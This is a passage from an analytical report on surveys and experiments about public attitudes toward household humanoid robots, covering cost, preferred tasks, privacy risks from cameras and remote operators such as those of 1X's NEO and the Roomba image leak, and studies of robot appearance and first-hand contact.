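Altman Solon rounds the annual value of $4,368 to "nearly $5,000" and calls the scenario conservative. For these respondents it is closer to a maximum, since six hours and $14 are the upper ends of their answers. However, a robot might last several years. At $4,368 a year, NEO would pay for itself in about 4.6 years ($20,000 / $4,368), ignoring repairs and electricity.

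The subscription looks worse because, at $499 a month, it costs $5,988 a year, or about $19 for each of the 312 hours saved. A customer who values an hour at $14 would pay more than the saved time is worth to them. That may be one reason more of Altman Solon's respondents preferred to buy a robot outright (37%) than to subscribe (24%), although subscribers avoid the risk of owning a $20,000 robot that can't do simple chores such as folding a shirt.

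Cost was also the most common concern in both countries. In the YouGov poll of Americans, 60% worried about it, followed by reliability (49%), privacy and data security (48%), and the safety of family members (43%). A third worried about space. In Germany, 79% were concerned about the cost of buying and maintaining a robot, and 61% feared losing their own skills by relying on it too much. A lower price would therefore help, but it wouldn't persuade everyone, especially if the cheaper robots often broke down.

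### Which jobs people would hand over

YouGov reported that 93% of people wanted a robot's help with cleaning floors, but didn't say whom it had asked. It probably asked only the 38% who were interested in a household robot, because it would be strange for so many adults to want a robot's help when most weren't interested in having one. Bitkom asked about tasks only among the 557 people who could imagine using a humanoid, so the last column below converts the German answers into shares of everyone in the survey.

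| Task | YouGov, US | Rohleder, Germany | Share of all Germans surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying or organising the home | 86% | 87% | 42% |
| Cleaning (floors, in the US poll) | 93% | 73% | 35% |
| Washing dishes or handling the dishwasher | 87% | 64% | 31% |
| Cooking | not reported | 60% | 29% |
| Care (of elderly people or children, in the US poll) | 55% | 55% | 26% |
| Laundry | 86% | 49% | 24% |

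If the American percentages also refer only to interested people, about 35% of all adults want help with floors (0.93 × 0.38) and 21% want help with care (0.55 × 0.38). A reader of the headline might think that 55% of all adults want help with care.

People who like the idea of a robot generally want it for tidying and cleaning. Altman Solon's respondents ranked cleaning, security, cooking, laundry and receiving deliveries highest. Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026) reports that 48% of all Germans would use a humanoid only for simple tasks such as cleaning. Those are modest tasks for a $20,000 machine, and a robot vacuum already does some of them, so it is the harder household jobs that could justify a humanoid's price.

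Attitudes toward robots providing care depend more on the question's wording than attitudes toward any other task. For *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), Hexagon asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether they would prefer a human or a robot to care for sick people, elderly people or children. It found that 71% preferred a human and 12% a robot. People can prefer a human carer and still accept a robot's help when no human is available. YouGov and Bitkom asked about a robot's support, which sounds like help for a human carer rather than a replacement.

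In Hexagon's release, the technology ethicist Blay Whitby similarly argues that most people say no to care by a robot but yes to technology that helps them stay independent at home, although "it's the same technology, just framed differently". The survey didn't test this, and the two descriptions don't always refer to the same technology. For example, a stairlift helps someone stay independent but can't bathe them. Pew's 2017 question about a robot caregiver was fairer because it described the help in detail.

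GFU and Oliver Wyman found that people were more sceptical of robots doing more personal tasks, such as babysitting and body care. Conversation seems to bother people less. In Bitkom's survey, 57% could imagine talking to a humanoid, compared with 48% who could imagine using one at home. Only 14% thought a humanoid could replace social contacts for them, and 53% worried about giving up control in their own home.

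### Men, women and older people

Men were keener than women in the YouGov poll, by 43% to 33%, a gap that is probably too large to be chance in a sample of this size. But GFU and Oliver Wyman found almost no difference between the sexes in Germany. The way the robot is described may matter, since a question that brings to mind a gadget could attract more men than one that brings to mind less housework. Altman Solon's finding about Optimus fits this idea, because women responded better to a softer humanoid. But Altman Solon compared designs, and neither of the other two polls tested different descriptions.

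Age made a larger difference. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, 52% were interested, compared with 40% of those aged 35 to 54 and 26% of those aged 55 and over. Younger Germans were also more open. As in the earlier surveys, the people most likely to need help at home soon were the least enthusiastic. Younger people may think of the robot as a convenience. Older people have to consider what would happen if it fell over, and they may doubt that they could operate it or that it would arrive in time to be useful to them.

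Altman Solon found that parents were about as comfortable as everyone else with a humanoid in the house, despite the risk a heavy machine might pose to children. In GFU and Oliver Wyman's poll, respondents who already paid for a cleaner or other help were more open to a humanoid than those who did not. Income could largely explain this, since people with higher incomes were also more open and are more likely to have a cleaner. People who pay for help may also be used to someone else doing the housework, in which case they would be comparing the robot with a cleaner rather than with doing the work themselves.

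### From the stock room to the living room

People are more willing to accept robots where they don't have to deal with them. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, July 2026) reported on a survey of Americans by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy. Most people would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% would be comfortable with them at the self-checkout. The article gives no sample size, so the precision of that figure is unclear. Customers may also object to a robot at the checkout because it is taking a cashier's job, an objection that doesn't apply to a home robot that vacuums for someone who has always done it themselves. In YouGov's 2025 poll, only 21% mentioned job losses as a concern about household robots.

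Hexagon, a measurement technology company, found a similar order in October and November 2025. Across the nine countries it surveyed, 63% of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, 45% in hospitals and clinics, and 39% in classrooms. Hexagon's technology chief concludes that the path to adoption "runs through industry, not around it". Hexagon has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its customers are in industry, and being comfortable with robots in warehouses doesn't necessarily lead to wanting one at home.

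In Hexagon's survey, 63% of respondents in China said they would be comfortable with a robot at home, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom. Hexagon told respondents that robots don't always look like people, and its definition covered machines that build products, deliver goods or help at home. So the 63% doesn't measure comfort with humanoids specifically, and some of those respondents may have been thinking of a robot vacuum.

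Three quarters of Chinese adults had encountered a robot in real life, while the UK had the least contact with robots of any country surveyed. Worry follows a similar pattern. DailyCADCAM's *Hexagon Publishes Robot Generation Global Survey Report* (2026) reports that 52% of adults in the UK and 29% in South Korea worry that something might go wrong around robots. The figure is 45% in both the United States and Brazil, according to TechIntelPro's *Hexagon Study Reveals Global Divide in Attitudes Toward Robotics* (2026). Hexagon also surveyed Japan, but its June release gives no separate figure for how comfortable Japanese or South Korean adults would be with a robot at home.

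Hexagon infers that fear of robots is highest in countries where people see them least often. That may be true, but nine countries are a small sample for testing it, and China and Britain differ in many ways besides the number of robots. Chinese drivers were also the most favourable of nine nationalities to in-car monitoring, which suggests that part of China's lead comes from a more positive view of new technology generally. Comparing people within each country who have and haven't encountered a robot would at least remove the national differences.

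Capelouto expects American attitudes to improve as companies use more robots. But in Eurobarometer surveys, European opinion of robots fell between 2012 and 2017 even as the share of people who had used one grew.

### People who already know a robot

*People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, September 2026) reports a survey in which 78% of people had negative views of humanlike robots, but 88% of the few who had interacted with one had a positive experience. People who had interacted with one were nearly three times as interested in buying one as people who had only seen humanoids in films or on television. Koetsier concludes that scepticism "flips completely" once people meet a robot.

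Koetsier's post omits the pollster, sample size and questions, so these figures are weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that opinions flipped, because the 78% is about opinions of humanoids and the 88% is about how a meeting went. Someone can enjoy meeting a robot and still think humanoids are a bad idea. People who go to see robots are also likely to be fonder of them already. Without a starting figure, "nearly triples" could mean a rise from 4% to 11% or from 20% to 58%.

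Self-selection is an even bigger problem in a reader poll. In August 2026, Live Science's *Have your say* invited readers to vote on whether they would trust a humanoid robot with their chores. Suppose 100,000 people saw such an invitation and 20% of them liked the idea. If 5% of the enthusiasts voted but only 1% of the others did, there would be 1,000 votes in favour and 800 against, so the poll would show 56% support. The comments can still be useful. Pollsters could add the suggestion in the headline of Live Science's *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'* to their list of tasks, but the vote can't show how many people agree with it.

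Far more people have lived with simpler robots. Bitkom's *Ein Drittel gibt Haushaltsrobotern Namen* (2026) reports that 26 million people in Germany have a robot at home that vacuums, cleans windows or mows the lawn, and that a third give theirs a name. Use of robot vacuums rose from 26% to 33% in two years. Oliver Wyman's *Nearly Half Of German Users Consider Household Robots Part Of The Family* (2025) found that 47% of users saw an individual personality in their robot and 40% considered it part of the family.

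Manufacturers may hope that this affection will carry over to humanoids, but an owner who is happy with a robot vacuum may see no need for a large machine that opens the cupboards. Bitkom could investigate this by comparing how robot-vacuum owners and other people answer its question about humanoids. It would need to control for age and income, since younger and richer Germans are more open to robots and may also be more likely to own a robot vacuum.

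## Cameras, microphones and remote operators in the home

In YouGov's 2025 poll, 48% of Americans were worried about privacy and data security with a household robot. How justified that worry is depends on what data the robot can collect and who can see it.

### What a moving robot can learn

A smart speaker picks up what people say near it, and its owner chooses which room to put it in. A robot with a camera moves from room to room, so it can also record who is at home, where they sleep, what is on the desk and which medicines are on the bathroom shelf.

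*Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a video of a NEO robot's head, a "factory defect" without a body, that staff at 1X use as a smart display. The head has cameras, microphones, speakers and an internet connection, and it starts a film on the television when someone asks for one. It sees one room from one angle on its shelf, but could see the whole home if it were on a body that walks and opens doors.

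A robot also collects several kinds of data in one place. A household's speaker, doorbell and thermostat may come from three companies, which may not link their records to each other or to one person. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is it always watching?* that a robot's sounds, images and maps are linked from the start, which makes it easier to infer things that nobody told it. A cough, a new pill box and three days in bed are together stronger evidence of illness than a cough alone.

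Several groups of people might see or hear these recordings:

- the maker, which may want them to run or improve the robot;
- contractors, who label the objects in images so that software can learn to recognise them;
- remote operators, who see through the robot's cameras while they control it;
- other members of the household, who may use the same app or ask the robot about someone else;
- intruders, who might steal recordings or take control of the robot.

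### Nineteen people and a robot for the family

Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults by video call in March and April 2024 about a social robot, meaning one designed to interact with people. The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and were 46 years old on average. All owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers combined the features of five models sold on Amazon into a single specification for a robot that recognised faces and voices, expressed itself, adapted to its user, mapped the home and connected to the internet. The specification didn't include housework, so the answers are about a talking companion with a camera and apply less directly to a humanoid that does chores.

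To make the robot seem real, the interviewers told participants they were helping a company gather feedback, and revealed the deception afterwards. They avoided the words "privacy" and "security" until the last part of the interview. Nearly all participants raised privacy or security concerns before then, which is better evidence that they had these concerns than agreement with a direct question would be.

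The participants considered seven scenarios. "Most" here means 55% to 75% of them, or 11 to 14 people.

| The robot is for | Main reactions |
|---|---|
| Yourself | Most had few or no privacy or security concerns |
| A child | Most had at least one such concern |
| An older relative | Most were comfortable, but about half doubted that the relative could use it |
| The whole household | About half worried that other users would get at their data |
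| Education | The main worry was misinformation |
| Medical care | The main worry was unreliable decisions |
| Therapy | About half thought it would work less well than a human therapist |

Privacy worries varied mainly with who would be exposed. When the scenario was about a task, participants worried more about whether the robot would get things right. Therapy raised no new privacy concerns, which is surprising given what people tell therapists. But the scenarios came in a fixed order, and participants may have felt they had already expressed those concerns.

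Bell and colleagues say in their discussion that participants were much more cautious about robots for children and elderly people than for themselves. Their results support this for children, but most participants were comfortable with robots for elderly relatives, and the most common doubt was about ease of use.

About half of the participants were uneasy about audio and video recording, but only a few mentioned the robot's ability to move around. One of those few imagined that it could "dig through my purse and look at my credit cards". The others may have overlooked movement because they compared the robot with Alexa and ChatGPT, which can't move around a home. One woman had no concerns because the idea was so new that she "wouldn't even know where to begin". Low concern about an unfamiliar product may therefore not last.

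The participants wanted to know what the robot collects and infers, what the data are for and who receives them. They also asked for practical controls:

- a light or sound that shows when the robot is recording;
- a way to review and delete recordings;
- covers for the sensors, or a way to unplug them;
- parental controls, which one participant wanted to include a request for permission before each use of a child's image.

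One woman wanted "a kill switch to not have anything be recorded", meaning a button that would give her control. Opponents of drunk-driving technology use "kill switch" for something that takes control away from the car's owner.

### Intimate pictures from test vacuums

In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum took pictures inside homes in North America, Europe and Asia. According to the original investigation, quoted by beSpacific, the images went to iRobot's servers in Massachusetts, then to the San Francisco company Scale AI, which sent them to its contract workers around the world. Workers in Venezuela hired to label household objects shared at least 15 of the images in online groups. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child.

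MIT Technology Review published the investigation in December 2022. iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the photographs came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer's data had been shared. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the photographs. Scale AI told the magazine that the workers had broken their own agreements, according to Proteus Cyber's *Roomba Says Sensitive Pics Leaked Online*.

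Nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection then contacted MIT Technology Review, which published their accounts in *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Several had signed a general agreement of about 1,300 words that allowed iRobot to use images for "machine learning and object detection" but did not mention that other people would look at the images. An iRobot spokesperson said that tests involving labelled images had their own specific terms. The company refused to release the agreements for the leaked pictures, so it remains unclear whether the people in them had received a plainer warning.

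The testers who came forward were presumably among the angriest, but they had not started out as sceptics. One, Greg, had tested more than 50 products and enjoyed it. He expected people to review some of the recordings, but far fewer than they did. His advice to anyone thinking of buying a Roomba was "I just wouldn't buy one, flat out". Another tester had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing video with a third party. A third, Igor, who works in IT at a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly, but he objected that a contractor had been able to export the images.

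The testers had used the robot several times a week, and at least one liked it enough to buy one later. From using it, they learned how well it cleaned but not who was looking at the pictures. A survey of satisfied owners can mislead in the same way, because their approval may be based on a mistaken idea of where the recordings go.

Expert reviews may not have helped either. Consumer Reports rated iRobot's vacuums best for privacy and security among those it reviewed in 2021, and a security firm found no problems with one model in 2022, according to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*. Protecting a vacuum against hackers does not stop a contractor's employee with authorised access from taking a screenshot.

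The leak doesn't seem to have put people off robot vacuums in general, since their use in Germany has risen in the last two years. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, but its founder mainly blamed Chinese competition, Fortune reported.

### NEO and the person in the headset

People looked at the vacuums' pictures afterwards, whereas NEO's remote operators can watch live. When 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) stated that owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it didn't yet know. According to The Jerusalem Post, chief executive Bernt Børnich acknowledged that human operators would do most of the work at first, which is a larger role than that description suggests.

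Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch. It took two minutes to fold a shirt and almost fell over while closing the dishwasher, and Stern called the operator a "human puppet master" in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of the tasks in the test by itself. "Expert" and "puppet master" both refer to the person wearing the headset, and a poll's results might well depend on which term it used.

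1X also wants to train the robot on recordings from customers' homes. "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product," Børnich said, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. The company announced several safeguards. The description of the ear light comes from Captain Compliance, which sells privacy services, and descriptions of the others come from 1X or from press reports of its plans.

| Safeguard | What it leaves open |
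|---|---|
| The owner approves remote control and sets the hours | The owner decides for everyone else at home |
| The software blurs people in the operator's view | Letters, screens and medicine labels may stay readable |
| Operators can't take the robot into no-go zones, such as bedrooms | The camera may see in through an open door |
| A light on the ear shows that someone is watching | Visitors may not know what the light means |
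| The robot listens only when someone addresses it | The microphones must pick up speech to detect this |

The gaps in the right-hand column are based on how 1X and the press describe the safeguards. A test of the finished robot might find fewer gaps, or different ones. Reports differ on the blurring. Ynetnews describes it as a promise to anyone who doesn't wish to appear, which would require visitors to know about the camera and speak up. The Jerusalem Post describes it as an optional feature of the operator's view.

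These measures mostly limit what an operator sees during a session, so they would not have prevented the Roomba leak, which involved stored images. For stored data, the relevant protection is the right to refuse some kinds of collection and sharing, which BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says 1X offers. But a customer who refuses may still need an operator for chores such as laundry.

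Børnich conceded that a security breach is always possible. An intruder who took over NEO would control a robot that can lift more than 150 pounds, whereas one who took over a smart speaker could listen and talk. NEO also has a 5G connection, so switching off the home Wi-Fi might not disconnect it. InsideEVs reported that one person commenting on a TikTok video about NEO wrote, "That’s not a privacy concern that’s a security risk." Another thought that $500 a month would be better spent on a weekly cleaning service.

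A remote operator can see much of what a cleaner sees, such as the bedroom and the post on the table. Millions of people accept this from a cleaner, but they have usually met the cleaner and know when the cleaner has left. The Robot Report argues that 1X should openly sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely, and tell customers whenever a person is in control. That would at least end the confusion about what customers are buying. The article also recommends keeping operators anonymous, which is reasonable for the workers but would prevent customers from finding out who has operated the robot in their home.

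A year after NEO's launch, it is too early to say how owners feel about its remote operators. Koetsier called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November 2026 and wrote that its chief executive had promised to get robots into homes before the end of the year. According to the headline of Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), humanoids have finally reached people's flats with one "awkward nuance", which is that NEO still works under an operator in a headset. 1X announced in a January 2026 press release that NEO was starting to learn on its own, but OODA Loop reported the same year that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. Without that list, customers can't estimate how many hours a week an operator would be looking around their homes.

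### Putting a number on the worry

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about NEO soon after describing the operators to its readers. It mentioned remote control by a human, then asked how people felt about a robot "learning skills based on your in-home data". The counts below are from TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, and the percentages are shares of the 870 votes.

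| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, but a housekeeping robot would be awesome | 409 | 47% |
| Awful and a total breach of privacy | 340 | 39% |
| What they had always dreamed of | 73 | 8% |
| Happy for the robot to train in their home | 48 | 6% |

TechRadar called the first group a majority, though it is slightly under half. Fewer than 0.2% of its nearly half a million followers voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the public, or even TechRadar's readers, think. The question also combined learning from recordings with the use of a live operator, and someone might accept one but not the other.

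Privacy accounted for 7% of the comments on video reviews of home social robots on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, according to a study by Gao and colleagues that Bell and colleagues cite. This figure measures how often commenters brought up privacy, and people commenting on a video mostly discuss what they have just seen. Many of those who didn't mention privacy might still refuse a robot because of it.

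A choice experiment would give a more useful figure. Researchers would show each person several pairs of robots and ask which one they would take, while randomly varying the price, the remote operation, where the robot processes its recordings and whether its camera has a cover. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a robot's appeal. Suppose a camera cover raised the appeal score by 0.3 and each extra $1,000 in price lowered it by 0.1. The cover would be worth

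0.3 / 0.1 × $1,000 = $3,000.

The researchers would have to vary the list of chores separately from the presence of an operator. Otherwise, people might assume that a robot without an operator can do less, and the experiment would mix their dislike of strangers with their desire for a robot that does more chores. The researchers should also vary the operator's purpose. In Pew's 2017 survey, more Americans said they would feel better about a robot caregiver if a human monitored it by camera than said they would feel worse. Many people apparently welcome someone who watches a robot to keep a patient safe, but might not want the same person to fold their clothes.

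Some evidence suggests that people would pay for protection. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which buyers of smart home devices were willing to pay extra for better security. Most of Patibandla and Greer's respondents also wanted their car to process data locally. Neither result shows how much people would pay for a robot that never sends video out of the house.

### Does a smart speaker prepare people for a robot?

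Plenty of people already live with sensors. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew Research Center in February. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these shares of adults who have each device with AI features at home:

| Device | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 35% | 33% | 41% | 36% | 24% |
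| Smart doorbell | 18% | 18% | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| Robot vacuum | 13% | 9% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| Smart thermostat | 11% | 7% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

Between 35% and 77% of adults therefore have at least one of these devices. The higher figure assumes that nobody owns two. Pew asked people whether they had a vacuum, doorbell or thermostat of this kind, and then whether it had AI features, which some owners may not know. Vacuums can navigate without a camera, so fewer than 13% of adults may have a camera moving around the floor.

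People who accept a microphone in the living room won't necessarily accept a robot, because the smart devices already in homes are poor comparisons. A doorbell camera normally points at the street, and a thermostat measures the air. The robot vacuum is the closest equivalent, but most Americans don't have one.

The age pattern doesn't fit the argument well either. In YouGov's poll, interest in a household robot was highest among adults under 35 and fell steadily with age. But in Pew's survey, ownership of all four devices peaked between ages 30 and 49, and people over 65 were slightly more likely than those under 30 to have a robot vacuum. Money and housing probably explain much of this, since many people in their twenties can't afford the devices or don't own a home where they could put a camera on the front door. That is a reason not to treat ownership as a measure of attitude.

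People can own a device and still distrust it. Roughly seven in ten of Gottfried and colleagues' respondents expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to make it more secure. If speaker owners are as likely as everyone else to expect less security, about a quarter of all adults have a smart speaker and hold this view (0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25).

Some of Bell and colleagues' participants, all of whom owned smart devices, worried about the technology but used it anyway. One woman regularly deleted her speaker's recordings and thought a robot would be more worrying because it could infer more. Another found it "terrifying" how much technology companies knew about her, but regarded this as part of the "social contract" with them. Such people might well buy a robot, but that wouldn't mean they approved of how it handled their data. Most participants, however, had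 few concerns about having a robot themselves, so experience with speakers may make a first robot easier to accept. The interviews can't test this, because they included nobody without a smart device for comparison.

### People who did not choose the robot

Most of the questions in these surveys are for the buyer, but a camera that moves around the home records everyone there. In the Roomba tests, one person signed for the household. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that this person had to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". iRobot had encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, "including children", but keeping a toddler out of every room the robot cleans for weeks is harder than putting away a letter.

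Flatmates and visitors have even less say. One of Bell and colleagues' participants was comfortable with a shared robot but thought a roommate might not be. Another wanted to keep guests from accessing the robot and its data. People who ride in or rent cars with sensors have similar concerns, but a passenger can postpone a private conversation until the ride is over, while someone who lives with a robot can't. Asking a friend to switch off their robot is awkward, particularly when it is in the middle of a task such as cooking.

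Bell and colleagues also cite a survey of US adults, four fifths of them parents, who thought a robot would be useful in shared spaces such as the living room but worried about guests and children, who may understand the risks less well. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data *from* children under 13 but not of data *about* them, so it might not cover a robot that films a child playing while it talks to the parent. One mother in the interviews was already careful about where her daughter got changed, because a device with a camera might be in the room.

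Children have their own views. In workshops with six families, also cited by Bell and colleagues, parents and children negotiated case by case which privacy-sensitive tasks a robot should be allowed to do. Such negotiation would be hard to reproduce in an app where one adult sets the permissions.

Relatives may buy a robot for an older person and also use it to watch them. One man in the interviews thought a robot would be "a really good watchdog" for his mother because it could notify the family if anything happened to her. He would get much of the peace of mind, though she would have to live with the camera. Other participants feared that a robot would get older people to reveal sensitive information. One participant trusted medical privacy law to protect such data, but HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers a robot only if a healthcare provider, insurer or similar organisation supplies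 it.

None of the participants was over 64, so they were guessing how their parents would feel. The parents may object less than one would expect, since more than half of the people aged 65 and over in Pew's survey welcomed human monitoring of a robot caregiver. But Pew did not say who would be watching, and a nurse who checks that the robot gives the right pills is different from a son who can see what time his mother gets up. An alert after a fall also reveals much less than live video. Researchers could ask parents and their adult children about these options separately and see how often they agree.

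## Experiments on robot appearance and first-hand contact

Most people who answered the polls on household robots had only a brief description of the robots. Researchers at the University of Washington instead showed people pictures of robots working in a home, and the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, let shoppers drive a robot.

### Imagined robots for eight tasks

For *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025) ran two online questionnaires with 76 Americans and Britons from the opt-in panel Prolific. They used image generators to make pictures of the same humanoid helping an older person with each of eight tasks. A second set of pictures showed special-purpose robots, each built for one of those tasks. Several of these resembled existing products, such as a stairlift, a motorised wheelchair and a Roomba, but the machines for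 dressing, cooking and laundry were imaginary.

In the first questionnaire, 40 people saw the two pictures side by side and said which robot they would prefer to have in their home for that task.

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Managing medicines | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
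| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| All tasks (asked separately) | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

Radka and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer special-purpose robots to humanoids. But each type came first for four tasks. The special-purpose robots came first where the picture showed something people can already buy, and in three of the four tasks where the humanoid came first, the special-purpose robot was imaginary. Participants may therefore have been choosing proven products over unproven ones, whatever their shape. Details in the pictures also mattered. The cooking machine was shown holding a sharp utensil, and one participant called it "a little scary with silver ware".

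The overall preference is also weak. In the second questionnaire, 21 of 36 people put special-purpose robots first overall and 13 put the humanoid first. Across both groups, the totals were 39 and 28. If people had no real preference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in five.

The second questionnaire produced the same order of preference for every task except eating, where the special-purpose robot came first. But between 17% and 56% of people, depending on the task, called the humanoid unacceptable, although hardly anyone had chosen "neither" in the first questionnaire. Such objections didn't show in the first questionnaire because someone who would never let a humanoid carry them upstairs could pick the stairlift instead.

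### Why people chose the smaller machine

Participants described the humanoid as bulky and unnecessary for simple jobs, and expected a machine built for one job to be cheaper and more reliable. Many people who told pollsters they wanted a robot for cleaning might therefore be happy with a robot vacuum. Participants worried most about being carried upstairs by a humanoid. They feared it would stumble or run out of battery, and one wrote, "I would absolutely not in a million years want this."

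For dressing, medicines and stairs, the humanoid also raised more privacy concerns than the special-purpose robots did. Part of the reason was its blank, dark face, which reminded one participant "heavily of a security camera". Some of the difference is sensible, because a stairlift has little reason to carry a camera. But a robot's looks are a poor guide to what it records. If a maker gave a humanoid a friendlier face but kept the same sensors, people might worry less than they should.

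Most ratings of the effect on people's sense of agency, or feeling of being in control, were neutral. The exception was a humanoid feeding someone, which participants tended to think would reduce it. One person disagreed, writing that such a robot would give "dignity and autonomy" to people who have trouble feeding themselves. People who need such help might well agree, but the researchers did not recruit people who already needed it.

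The instructions probably raised the ratings of all the robots, because participants were told to assume that the robots were "extensively tested" and approved by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. Several people gave this as their reason for trusting the humanoid. Like the polls on alcohol detectors in which people were asked to assume the technology was reliable, the ratings measure attitudes toward a product that has already passed its tests.

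### Real humanoids, first alone and then at work

Radka and colleagues then showed the 36 people in the second questionnaire photographs of nine real humanoid robots against a white background, and asked them to choose their three favourites and three least favourites. Tesla's Optimus was chosen most often as a favourite and least often as a least favourite. Opinions were split on most of the others, including 1X's NEO, which some found sleek and one described as "a human dressed as a robot".

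Optimus did less well in Altman Solon's survey, where it appealed mainly to men. Two thirds of the people who answered this questionnaire were men, which may explain the difference.

Some people chose a robot because it looked human, others because it was obviously a machine. The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a near-human appearance starts to repel them. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, which pools 49 studies with 3,556 participants, describes earlier findings on the hypothesis as inconclusive. For care homes, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends simple, friendly shapes over imitations of people.

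Finally, participants saw marketing pictures of NEO, Optimus and the American humanoid Figure 02 doing chores. Reactions were now positive overall. People agreed that the robots would be useful and safe and that they would feel comfortable with one at home, but they were neutral about privacy and agency. Seeing the robots at work may have helped, but the questions had also changed. Participants rated statements this time, whereas earlier they had to name robots they disliked. The companies had also chosen pictures in which the robots succeed.

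Radka and colleagues asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, and all six said no. The panel is too small to represent everyone with a disability, but its members already used robots for assistance at home. Radka and colleagues acknowledge that looking at a picture is very different from sharing a room with a six-foot metal object.

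A bad first impression can also fade quickly. *Relational Appliances* (2026) describes a robot with a humanlike face, placed inside a refrigerator to encourage healthy habits. Some participants found it "scary" or "skull-like" before it spoke, but many said they were comfortable within a few interactions, a change that studies using only pictures of robots can't measure.

### Driving Spot in a shopping mall

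In summer 2025, the RAI Institute opened a free exhibit in the CambridgeSide mall. Visitors could use a simplified game controller to drive Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, around an obstacle course. Every few weeks, the staff changed the scenery to resemble a factory, a home, a hospital or a disaster site.

In *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot*, Park, Van de Zande and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys that 753 visitors completed just before and just after driving Spot. Half of the drives lasted three and a half minutes or less. Visitors rated the same five settings whatever scenery they drove through, using a scale from 1 to 5. They rated comfort by how they would feel if they encountered "a robot" in each setting, and suitability by how well "this robot" would work there. The effect size *r* runs from 0 to 1, and Park and colleagues call values of about 0.3 or more moderate and most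 lower values small.

| Setting | Comfort before | Change | *r* | Suitability before | Change | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.03 | +0.21 | 0.24 | 4.02 | +0.15 | 0.18 |
| Office | 3.66 | +0.19 | 0.19 | 3.41 | +0.29 | 0.30 |
| Outdoors or disaster | 3.42 | +0.46 | 0.43 | 4.20 | +0.08 | 0.09 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | +0.23 | 0.22 | 3.32 | +0.22 | 0.25 |
| Home | 3.31 | +0.21 | 0.21 | 3.23 | +0.33 | 0.34 |

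Visitors' comfort with a robot at home rose by the same amount as their comfort with one in a factory, so the gap stayed at 0.72 points. Even after driving, they were less comfortable with a robot at home (3.52) than they had been with one in a factory beforehand (4.03). Ratings for the home had more room to rise, since they started further from the top of the scale.

The institute concludes that short encounters can raise comfort in the social settings where people are most ambivalent. Comfort in those settings did rise, but no more than in the factory, where people were already at ease. The table's figures for suitability support the institute's argument better, because suitability rose most at home. Visitors saw that Spot could get through tight spaces and around obstacles, which a household robot must do, but it did no housework in the exhibit, so they didn't learn whether it could do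 chores such as loading a dishwasher. Afterwards, fewer visitors named cooking as a job they would want a robot to do (9%, down from 15%), and more named entertainment or play (19%, up from 7.5%).

The increase in comfort at home is modest. Dividing it by the spread of visitors' first answers gives

0.21 / 1.13 ≈ 0.19 standard deviations.

This effect is about as large as the fall in Europeans' general view of robots between 2012 and 2017, though the questions and samples were very different. It is impressive for a few minutes' driving, but much smaller than the complete reversal that Koetsier said happens when people meet a robot. It is also an average, and individual changes varied so widely that some visitors must have become less comfortable.

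Women's comfort with a robot at home rose from 3.08 to 3.34, still below the men's starting score of 3.48. After driving, children were more comfortable with the idea (3.78) than adults aged 18 to 44 (3.33). A third of the sample was under 18 and only 13 people were 65 or older, so the exhibit provides very little evidence about the age group that might need a robot's help soonest.

### Did visitors change their minds about other robots?

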